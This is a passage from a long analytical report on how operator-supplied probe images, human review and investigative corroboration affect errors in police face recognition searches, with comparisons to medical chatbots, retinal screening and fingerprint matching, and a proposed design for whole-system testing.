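The results contained several warnings. Only one of the 486 images on the two candidate lists showed Williams. It was his expired licence photograph, which ranked ninth on the ROC list for similarity to the thief. The NEC list didn't include him, and his current photograph was on neither list.

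Disagreement between algorithms and a low rank for a candidate's other photographs are the signs, described earlier, that the person sought may not be in the gallery. Each could have an innocent explanation here, since the NEC software was old and the expired photograph might have been closer to the still in pose or lighting. Still, a rule that accepted a candidate only when the algorithms all ranked that person first would have rejected Williams.

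The third opportunity was the comparison, which the Major Cities Chiefs Association's guidance calls "arguably the most important" step. The shared features the analyst found are weak evidence of a match, because almost any candidate on a list selected for similarity will have some. A single clear difference, such as in the shape of an ear, would have been more informative, but a poor still may not show one.

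The investigation that followed relied on the same evidence. According to the complaint filed by Williams's lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Detroit police put Williams's photograph in a lineup of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. The contractor picked Williams, but had not been present at the theft and knew the thief only from the surveillance video. The identification therefore came from a second person comparing Williams's photograph with the same poor footage, not from an eyewitness.

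Detectives did not ask Williams where he had been during the theft before they arrested him in front of his family in January 2020. He had been driving home from work, and a video he had posted online supported this. A judge could also have refused the arrest warrant, but the complaint alleges that the request did not mention the quality of the still or that the contractor had not seen the theft. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. In the settlement, Detroit agreed not to arrest people based only on a lineup that follows a face search.

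A lineup is weak evidence when software chose the suspect by searching millions of faces for someone who looks like the culprit. Suppose a lead has an even chance of being right, and a witness picks the culprit half the time when the culprit is in the lineup. If witnesses would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time, a pick raises the chance that the police have the right person from 50% to 91%. If they would pick an innocent lookalike 30% of the time, a pick raises it only to about 63%. These percentages are invented, but whatever the exact figures, a lineup can add less evidence as the software gets better at finding lookalikes.

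### When investigators have better evidence

New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. According to Amsterdam News (2025), a face search had produced his photograph, and the victim picked it from a set of photos. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6 inches. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* adds that he spent two days in custody and that prosecutors continued the case after the defence offered evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. His public defenders at the Legal Aid Society count seven such wrongful arrests in five years.

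A headshot doesn't show height, so neither the algorithm nor a reviewer could have caught this error from the picture, but an investigator could have caught it by measuring the person's height.

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, had a similar chance to catch an error with a man named Dillon, whom they suspected of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in 2023. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the key evidence against his alibi was a face search match. The police dismissed the alibi because of the match, when they should have investigated the alibi to check whether the match was right. Dillon was later cleared, and the ACLU sued on his behalf in June 2026. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, describes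 a wider pattern there of police treating face search candidates as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, instead of as leads to investigate.

Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, identified Alain Vizcay Osorio as the man who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Police arrested Osorio on a warrant and jailed him in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio sued, alleging that Kilmer had relied on face recognition alone, against his department's policy.

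On 6 November 2026, the federal judge S. Chad Meredith allowed the suit to continue. He wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he got Osorio's name. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Kilmer denies wrongdoing. At this stage a court asks only whether the allegations would amount to a violation if they were true, so the ruling does not establish what Kilmer did. It does show that a magistrate's check on a warrant depends heavily on the detective, because a magistrate who doesn't know that a name came from a face search cannot ask what else supports it.

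A fourth case began in Fargo, North Dakota, where a face match led to the arrest of a woman from Tennessee. She spent 108 days in jail, according to a headline from CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), and the city now faces a lawsuit. A wrong match can evidently keep someone in jail for months when they live far from the police who are looking for them.

Of these arrests, only Robert Williams's clearly adds to the evidence against poor probe images, and corroboration failed in his case too. The reports on Trevis Williams, Dillon, Osorio and the Tennessee woman don't establish whether the picture was a sharp photograph or a blurred still, or whether anyone had edited it. A good image can also produce a false lead, particularly in a large gallery. The accounts of the Trevis Williams, Dillon and Osorio cases do establish a failure of corroboration, because the height, the distance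 or the absence from the bank contradicted the match.

British inspectors found that corroboration fails partly because some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

### Did New York skip a third of its reviews?

Reviewers can catch errors only in the searches they review. In November 2026, several outlets reported that about a third of some 26,000 New York searches had gone without a required check. The reports were based on an audit by New York City's Department of Investigation, whose inspector general for the NYPD published it on 17 November. The Chief reports that the auditors found the NYPD largely in compliance with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology, but identified gaps in training, oversight and record keeping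 for face recognition.

NYPD policy requires a colleague to look at each match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives receive it. The figure of a third for skipped supervisor reviews is uncertain because the vendor CaraComp gives conflicting accounts of which unit ran the searches. *Biometrics* (2026) attributes roughly 26,000 analyses in 2025 to the Facial Identification Section, the department's main face search unit, and reports that a different unit, the Intelligence Division, skipped supervisor review in about a third of its own searches. Yet it puts the number of unreviewed searches at 8,700, which is a third of 26,000. *Facial Recognition Systems*, which CaraComp published five days earlier, attributes all 26,000 searches to the Intelligence Division.

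The two versions cannot both be right. If the 26,000 belong to the Facial Identification Section, the unreviewed searches are a third of some other total, which could be much smaller. Either way, the figure counts only missing reviews, and nobody has reported how many of the unreviewed matches were false.

Which searches went unreviewed may matter more than how many. In a letter included in the auditors' report, the Legal Aid Society (2025) alleged that an Intelligence Division unit sometimes finds matches after the Facial Identification Section has found none. Legal Aid also cited the department's rule against searching outside its own collection of arrest and parole photographs without special approval. Legal Aid represents people the NYPD has arrested, so its claim is an accusation rather than a finding. But if it is correct, the second unit handles cases in which a search has already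 failed. A missing review would be most dangerous in these cases, because the image is more likely to be poor and the person sought is less likely to be in the police gallery.

CaraComp also reports that investigators had used public photographs of well-known people as stand-in images, against department policy. This method, which the NYPD once taught in its slides, therefore seems to have stayed in use despite the rule. The auditors made 17 recommendations, which the department says it is reviewing.

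### Is the real fault in the police work?

Face recognition researchers Merino and colleagues argue that people who describe the software as a single point of failure misunderstand how police are supposed to use it, which is to support an ordinary investigation. They write that in the known wrongful arrests, officers often skipped traditional steps, such as checking alibis and collecting key evidence, that could have eliminated the suspect. One of the group, Michael King, studied a failure closely for his expert report in the Williams lawsuit.

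The cases above largely support them. A few questions or phone calls might have cleared Robert Williams, Trevis Williams, Dillon and Osorio, and the police would have had a duty to make those checks even with better software. Nobody proposes banning tips from people either, although police have always received bad ones.

But the known cases are a biased sample. A wrongful arrest usually comes to light because the suspect can prove where they were, or because a plain fact such as their height rules them out. Someone of the right height who was home alone may never be able to show that the match was wrong. The cases that reach the newspapers are therefore the ones in which ordinary police work would have caught the error, so they are weak evidence of how often it would do so in general. For the same reason, CBS News's count of over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent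 years must be a minimum.

Poor input still does harm when the investigation is also at fault, because the two error rates multiply. Suppose a police force gets 100 false leads a year and its investigators stop 95% of them. They arrest five innocent people. If worse probe images double the false leads to 200, equally careful investigators will arrest ten. They will also clear 95 more people than before, but detectives may already have visited those people at home or at work.

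If reviewers are close to guessing on very poor images but still feel confident, as the researchers' experiment suggests, investigators receive a name that seems better supported than it is. They can discount a weak lead only if they know it is weak. "Possible match, from a still with 10 pixels between the pupils, ninth on one list and absent from the other" would prompt more caution than a name and a licence photograph. Investigators would also need to be told if the search used an edited image or a lookalike's portrait.

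How well investigation works as a safeguard depends on the share of false leads that investigators reject before an arrest, and police forces don't publish that figure.

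## Does the same gap appear in other AI systems?

When a police face search goes wrong, it is hard to tell how much of the error came from the operator's image rather than the algorithm, the reviewer or the investigation. Researchers in three other fields have measured the input as well as the model, so their results show the operator's effect more clearly. Patients who consulted chatbots got much less help from them than the benchmarks suggested, and nurses who photographed eyes often got no result, but fingerprint examiners made the software more accurate.

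### Medical advice from chatbots

Language models do very well on medical exams, but exam questions supply all the relevant symptoms, while someone who feels ill has to decide what to mention. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study from the University of Oxford, measured how much this difference matters.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones and pneumonia, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios, choose a course of action, and name the conditions behind their choice.

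Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses. For comparison, the researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models and asked them the same questions.

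| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

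Chatbot users chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so its success rate was at most about 48%.

The second row of the table shows two separate losses. On average, the models' success fell by about 26 percentage points when they had to rely on what participants told them, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. More than half of the total loss therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

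Part of that second drop comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, so longer lists had an advantage. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and participants wrote down 1.33. But participants also chose poorly from what the models offered. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those in participants' answers, so participants did only a little better than if they had picked at random.

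The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Another participant deliberately held something back to test the model's suggestions against it.

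Small omissions may have had large effects. Two participants whose scenario was a bleed around the brain both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o advised that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this mainly as inconsistency in the model, but missing input could also explain it, since a sudden start is an important warning sign.

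The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model responded to a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia, and ignored the rest of the message. The 26-point loss is therefore an upper estimate of the harm from incomplete descriptions.

Real patients might do better or worse than these participants, who were healthy and worked from a written description. A person with gallstones knows where it hurts, but may be frightened or in too much pain to type. The models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. More medical knowledge alone would not help much, though, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full description. A newer model would have to be better at asking for missing symptoms and making its main suggestion clear. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether stronger models would improve users' results.

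Medical training does not seem to remove the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Similarly, in the face-matching experiments described earlier, people with good algorithmic advice never did as well as the algorithm.

### Can software stand in for the users?

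Standard benchmarks did not predict these results. The researchers selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a common test based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a condition correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded with the matching scenario.

Developers often try to approximate real use by having a second language model play the user, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 simulated conversations, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the human participants' results.

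The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard, which makes its overestimate harder to correct than a constant one. If it had tracked human performance perfectly, the human score would have risen by one point for each extra point in the simulated score. For naming conditions, the human score changed by −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 points for the three models, so there was no useful relationship. For the course of action, it rose by 0.20 to 0.33 points. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

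Two studies from 2026 found similar problems outside medicine. Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service requests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The simulated users gave more information at the start, pushed back less when something went wrong, and tended to rate the agent more favourably. Many of the Oxford participants failed to give information up front, so a simulation like this would hide one of the main problems.

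*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the benchmark's retail tasks. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so a developer can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed number of points. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

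Direct comparisons of this kind were still scarce in 2025, according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025). The *Sim2Real* study recommends using simulated users for quick comparisons between models and testing any claim about real users with people. This advice seems right, and it also applies to face search research. When a researcher blurs a good mugshot by a set amount, a program supplies the bad input that an operator would have chosen. Such experiments can show how an algorithm responds to blur, but not how blurry officers' submitted stills are or what officers do after a failed search.

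### Eye photographs that the software refused

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses used to photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the process could take up to ten weeks. Google developed a system that could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

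*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports that, on Thai photographs, the system detected 96.8% of cases of moderate or worse disease, while the regional graders it was meant to relieve detected 73.4%. Both figures exclude the 4,595 of 29,943 images (about 15%) that the grader, the algorithm or both classed as ungradable, meaning not clear enough to judge.

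*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened when 11 Thai clinics used the system. The researchers, most of them from Google, watched nurses at work and interviewed them. Google's summary, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes regular visits over eight months.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a set standard, to keep its results accurate. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Slow internet connections added delays because the system had to upload each picture. One nurse said that patients had waited since six in the morning and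 that the clinic could screen only ten people in the first two hours.

If the system rejected a photograph, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected picture showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing it. New York's detectives reacted to failed face searches in much the same way, but a nurse still had the patient in the room and could take a new photograph.

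The system's diagnoses remained accurate in the clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The software detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its results. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients for signs of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. The gap between the laboratory and the clinic was therefore mostly in how many people got a result, and much less in how accurate the results were.

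Google's system still rejected many photographs after several more years of use. It has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Google employees, examined a random sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. The software detected 97.0% of severe cases, but this figure again covers only gradable photographs. It rejected 20.9% of the sample, although staff could take up to three photographs per eye and dilate the pupils if all of them failed.

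Human graders found only 13.1% of the same photographs ungradable, so the software rejected at least 351 that they could grade. Brant and colleagues explain that the developers deliberately set a strict standard to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that hospitals could in principle loosen it. The software rejected the photographs of 32.5% of people over 60 and 14.9% of younger people, possibly because cataracts and small pupils are more common with age.

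The 97.0% figure excludes patients whose photographs the software rejected. Suppose that 100 patients have severe disease and that the software rejects their photographs at the average rate. It would accept photographs from about 79 patients and recognise the disease in about 77 of them. The other 21 would depend on a referral, which the Indian programme gives to everyone with an ungradable photograph. The programme also referred the few severe cases that the software had mistaken for moderate ones. Brant and colleagues therefore report that it missed no severe case, although a referral protects only patients who make the second trip.

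Rejection rates vary widely between systems. A 2025 review, *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, found that between 3% and 24% of images were ungradable in several deployments. In another study, the software rejected 36% of images, while an ophthalmologist rejected only 16%. Some refusals are caused by missing images rather than blur. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) compared two products, one of which needs two photographs of each eye and so has trouble with patients who have only one eye. Missing images prevented that product from analysing 7.8% of patients, compared with 5.7% for the more flexible product.

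A system that rejects almost no photographs can be worse. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes software at an Indian community health centre that accepted the photographs of 682 of 686 eyes, but human graders judged 50 of the eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts. The software missed about a fifth of the cases that needed a referral and almost three-quarters of the cases of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling that threatens central vision. The study does not establish how many of these misses came from bad photographs, but a deployer who looked only at the acceptance rate would have thought the clinic's photographs were excellent.

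### Fingerprints marked by an examiner

A latent fingerprint is one that someone leaves by accident, for instance on a window frame. It is often partial or smudged, like a poor surveillance still. Before a search, an examiner can mark features on the image by hand, especially *minutiae*, the points where a ridge ends or splits. This takes time and expertise, so NIST wanted to know when it was worth the effort.

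Indovina, Dvornychenko and colleagues (2012), in *ELFT-EFS Evaluation of Latent Fingerprint Technologies*, gave 21 certified examiners common guidelines for marking latent fingerprints. NIST then searched a gallery of about 100,000 people for the prints, using software from five companies. It ran the same prints with the image alone, with the marked minutiae and ridge counts alone, and with the image plus a fuller set of marked features. The table shows how often four of the products ranked the right person first for 418 prints.

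| Software | Image alone | Markup alone | Image and markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagem | 63.4% | 40.4% | 65.6% |
| NEC | 57.7% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| 3M Cogent | 59.6% | 45.9% | 67.2% |
| Warwick Warp | 44.0% | 0.0% | 47.1% |

Markup raised accuracy by 2 to 9 percentage points when the software also had the image, but it was a poor substitute for the image itself. The fifth product, from Sonda, became less accurate, falling from 31.8% to 23.9% when an examiner merely outlined the part of the image to search, so operator input helps only if the software can use it well.

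The examiners normally worked without seeing the matching print. When NIST had people who could see it mark the prints again, accuracy rose by another 4 to 6 points in searches that included the image and by 12 to 15 points in searches that didn't. This second markup shows a best case, like the sketches that NIST's artist drew from photographs. Indovina and colleagues acknowledge that no examiner could mark prints this way in a real case, and they report the two kinds of markup separately.

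Examiners were also too pessimistic about some prints. They judged 17.6% of the prints unsuitable for identifying anyone, but at least one of the five products ranked the right person first for nearly half of these. A rule against searching with these prints would therefore have missed some correct leads, although an examiner might not have been able to confirm them. Leaving out doubtful minutiae, a more cautious way of marking prints, reduced accuracy in every case.

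By 2026, the benefit of markup had disappeared on some test prints. NIST's *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT)* (2026) tested software on 285 marked prints from solved FBI cases, using a gallery of about 1.6 million people. Innovatrics' software failed to rank the right person first for 0.70% of the prints, whether or not markup accompanied the image. With markup alone, it failed for 21.05%. ROC's software failed for 1.05% of the prints with or without markup, and it could not search on markup alone.

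The likely reason is that modern software finds most of the features without help. But 0.70% of 285 prints is only two prints, so markup had almost nothing left to improve. NIST also has a harder set of 2,272 prints, on which Innovatrics' software missed the right person 25.1% of the time and ROC's missed 33.7% of the time. Examiners marked these prints too, but the published results for both products cover only the images. Markup might still help with difficult prints, where an examiner's time would be most useful.

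A public benchmark can measure an operator's contribution, as NIST did in these tests by searching for the same print with and without the examiner's markings. Testers could make the same comparison with a surveillance still before and after editing. However, the fingerprint test measured careful work by certified specialists, and busy examiners in a police laboratory may mark prints less thoroughly.

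### How face searches differ

Operators in all four fields submit an input without knowing the right answer, but some can get better information. A patient can describe another symptom if the chatbot asks, and a nurse can take a new photograph. Fingerprint examiners and detectives usually have only what was left at the scene, though a detective may find more footage. Detectives have altered their inputs more than the other operators, by adding parts of other people's faces or replacing the suspect's face altogether.

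The person a detective is looking for may also not be in the gallery. This problem hardly arises in medicine. Every patient in the Oxford scenarios had some condition, and every clear photograph of an eye has a correct grade.

The Thai system's refusals caused trouble that everyone in the clinic could see, and researchers could count the refusals. A face search that always returns a fixed number of candidates gives no such warning once the software has found a face, so the harm from a bad image appears later, if at all, as a false lead. Software can also check the quality of face images, but a detective could edit a rejected photograph, as the Thai nurses did, until the software accepted it.

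The person harmed by a face search error also has less chance to prevent or notice it. A chatbot user who leaves out a symptom may get bad advice, but has good reason to describe the illness well and can ask again. A patient whose photograph is rejected at least knows that the test failed. A person wrongly identified by a face search had no part in choosing the image and usually does not know that a search took place. The operator may not hear about the mistake either, because another officer makes the arrest and the case may collapse months later. Operators who never learn which images led to wrong names have little opportunity to stop using such images.

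## How could a test measure the whole search rather than the algorithm alone?

To measure how well its face searches work, a police force has to count how many of the searches its operators actually make produce a true lead, how many produce a false lead, and how many produce no lead. The people counting must also know who is in the gallery, because otherwise they can't tell a miss from a correct "no lead".

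A *whole-system test* would produce these counts. It covers the operator's input choices, the algorithm and the human review together, and scores the name that reaches the investigator. No such test seems to have been published for police face search. Researchers have studied the performance of biometric systems in general much less in real-world settings than in laboratories, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024).

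### Technology, scenario and operational tests

Biometric systems recognise people by physical traits such as faces or fingerprints. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish the rules that laboratories follow when they test these systems. Their *Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021) divides tests into three types.

In a *technology evaluation*, testers run algorithms on a fixed collection of stored images, as NIST does. In a *scenario evaluation*, volunteers use a complete system in a setting that imitates the real one, such as a mock airport checkpoint. An *operational evaluation* measures a system in actual use, with the people normally involved. The last row of the table applies the standard's descriptions to a police search.

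| | Technology | Scenario | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | Algorithm | Complete system | Complete system in its own workplace |
| Do testers know the right answers? | Yes, apart from labelling errors | Yes, apart from recording errors | Only as far as local controls allow |
| Can others repeat the test? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Gap in a police search | Operator and reviewer | Operators' habits in real cases | Reliable counts of misses and false leads |

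The standard suits airports better than detective work because it assumes a "capture subject", a person who presents a face or finger to a sensor. A thief filmed by a shop's CCTV doesn't do that. The standard's defined roles include test subjects, administrators and observers, but not a person who chooses and submits a picture of someone else. A separate standard, ISO/IEC's *Scenario evaluation methodology for user interaction influence in biometric system performance* (2021), covers how users affect accuracy, but its "user" also appears to be the person in front of the camera.

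Some of ISO/IEC's definitions suit a police search. ISO/IEC counts results by *identification transaction*, which may include several attempts and searches for one person. Searching with five edited versions of the same still image therefore counts as one transaction with one result, so an operator cannot improve the statistics by trying again. According to the standard, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is not meaningful for a system that always returns a fixed number of candidates. To measure false leads from such a system, a tester has to score the reviewer's decision.

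### The British tests

In October 2025 the UK's National Physical Laboratory reported on two facial recognition algorithms for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software that British police forces were using to search the Police National Database, and the second report covers the intended replacement, from Idemia.

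Both tests used photographs from 2022 that the Metropolitan Police had collected for an earlier study of an NEC algorithm. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported that study. The 401 volunteers came from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Photographers took custody-style portraits and less formal pictures indoors and outdoors, and the volunteers added selfies. The photographers retook any smartphone picture that was blurred or showed closed eyes. The finished images had about 200 pixels between the pupils, whereas the stills in the experiments on human reviewers had 5 to 30.

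The gallery held about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people outside it. Without a threshold, the Cognitec software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513. The next table shows the results with a threshold. Its last column is an estimate for a gallery of 19 million images, about the size of the national collection, using the earlier formula for independent comparisons.

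| Threshold | Person in gallery: search finds them | Person not in gallery: search returns someone | Same, estimated for 19 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | No errors to scale up |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | About 20% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | About 94% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | Nearly 100% |

The estimate is rough because the test gallery, unlike the national one, had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, and because some algorithms hold their FPIR steady as a gallery grows. But the direction matters, because the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that at the setting the police use, the algorithm returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the gallery. That figure is consistent with a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, or with no threshold. At such a setting, most searches for people outside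 the national gallery would probably return somebody.

False positive rates also differed by race and sex. At the 0.8 threshold, 9.9% of searches with photographs of Black women who were not in the gallery returned a candidate, compared with 0.4% for Black men and almost none for white people.

The Home Office responds that a trained user and an investigating officer look at every potential match. The laboratory ran the searches in batches without operators and placed the effect of human review "beyond the scope" of its work. However, testers marked the eye positions by hand in 28 pictures whose first results looked odd, for instance because the software could not find the eyes. If all 28 were searches for people in the gallery that would otherwise have failed, and the published figures count the corrected results, the miss rate without this help would have been about 0.9% instead of 0.1%.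 Manual correction could therefore greatly reduce an algorithm's measured miss rate, even on excellent photographs.

The replacement algorithm did better still on the same photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that it ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. Every true match scored 3,981 or more and no false match scored above 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no errors. But the testers found that gap from the scores on these same photographs. They warn that real probe images vary in quality and that the police may have to adjust the threshold. A blurred still could lower a true match's score to well below 3,981.

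### The American tests

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested complete systems with volunteers. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) describes trials in 2023 and 2024 with more than 1,600 people. The trials tested the identity checks that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses at airports, where a camera photographs a traveller and software compares the photo with the one on their ID. For the main system, both steps worked more than 99% of the time. Matching succeeded for 98% of volunteers who identified as Black, the lowest rate of any group.

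A pilot system for pre-screened travellers shows the value of testing more than the matcher. Its matching was over 99% accurate, but its face capture worked only 93% of the time, because the software often failed to detect the face in a photograph. If matching succeeded in 99% of the remaining cases, about 92% of travellers would have got through both steps. A test of the matching algorithm on stored portraits would have recorded 99%. ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech* adds that the TSA introduced a manual photograph as a stopgap, so staff could make up for the software's failure.

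Police testers could borrow the design of the Department of Homeland Security's 2022 Biometric Technology Rally. In that test, 575 volunteers tried four camera systems over 11 days, and testers paired each system with ten matching algorithms, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*. With these 40 combinations, testers could change the camera system or the algorithm while keeping the other fixed, and so tell which was at fault. ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T’s Biometric Tech Rally Highlights Efficacy of Group Facial Recognition Systems* reports that the camera was usually at fault.

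Neither country's tests let an operator choose among frames, edit a picture or substitute another. The American volunteers could affect their own pictures by how they stood, and they wanted the system to recognise them. A police test needs operators who have to work with whatever the camera caught.

### Building a police test

Testers would start by drawing a random sample of real cases from the force's search logs. For each case, they would note where the picture came from, how many pixels lay between the pupils, what edits the operator made, and how many versions the operator tried. This would show the mix of inputs but not the error rates, because the logs rarely establish who was in the picture. In a sample of 400 cases, a practice that accounts for 10% of searches would usually make up 7% to 13% of the sample, which is close enough for estimating the mix.

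Some forces would have to change their record keeping first. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) reports that Police Scotland deletes a probe image within 48 hours if the search finds no match. This protects the people in the pictures but leaves failed searches out of the log. The force also keeps no record of search requests that supervisors refuse. Such records would show which images officers considered and which ones their supervisors thought unsuitable.

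To measure error rates, the testers need cases with known answers, which they can stage. Volunteers act out thefts or arguments in front of ordinary shop cameras, doorbells and phones, in the proportions found in the log. The testers add custody-style photographs of about half the volunteers to the gallery and check that it contains no old police photographs of the rest. Gallery photographs taken in the same month as the footage would make the task too easy. In one Scottish case the matching custody photograph was 27 years old, so the testers should use old identity photographs where volunteers have them. To include composites, they could ask people who watched an incident to describe the culprit to a police artist two days later.

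Working operators then receive the footage and a short case file, and handle the case as they normally would. They get the whole recording because choosing a frame is part of the job. They may sharpen the image, rotate the face, lower the threshold, search again or give up. If local practice includes searching with a lookalike's photograph, the testers must allow it, or they will measure more careful practice than the force's own. A reviewer then reports a name or reports nothing.

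Some staged cases should reach the operators disguised as ordinary casework. The operators would know that the force runs such tests, but not which cases are staged. Searching the real gallery for a staged case could cast suspicion on a real person for a crime that never happened. A test controller must therefore intercept every lead from a staged case before an investigator acts on it, and remove the name from police records.

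The system saves every version an operator submits, along with its threshold, candidate list and the reviewer's notes. The testers score only the final result of each case, as a true lead, a false lead or no lead. If the operator tries five versions and the last produces a wrong name, the case counts as one false lead. The testers could also use the saved versions to measure how much repeated searching raises the risk, which the earlier calculation could only place between 2% and 9.6%.

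Lastly, the testers run the unedited images through the same algorithm and gallery, without an operator. Suppose operators edited the picture in 200 staged cases where the gallery contained the person. The right person appeared on the candidate list in 110 cases with the original picture and in 120 with the edited one. Behind that net gain of 10, editing might have brought the right person onto the list in 25 cases and removed them in 15. The force could then look for the kinds of edit that helped and drop the others, much as NIST separated useful markup from the rest in its fingerprint test.

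Choosing a frame and editing it are different skills, so the rerun should include both the operator's frame before editing and one that software picked. A candidate list becomes a lead only after a reviewer examines it, so to find out whether editing changes the number of false leads, the testers would have to give the lists from the unedited images to other reviewers of similar skill who have not seen the edited images.

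### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A police force makes 1,000 searches, and the gallery contains the person sought in half of them. The operators submit 300 clean probe images, 600 degraded ones (such as blurred stills), and 100 substituted ones (such as a lookalike's portrait). For simplicity, the example ignores cases in which the reviewer picks the wrong person even though the right one is on the list.

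| | Clean | Degraded | Substituted | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 300 | 600 | 100 | 1,000 |
| List contains the mate, if the gallery does (L) | 98% | 70% | 10% | |
| Reviewer picks a listed mate (P) | 90% | 70% | 50% | |
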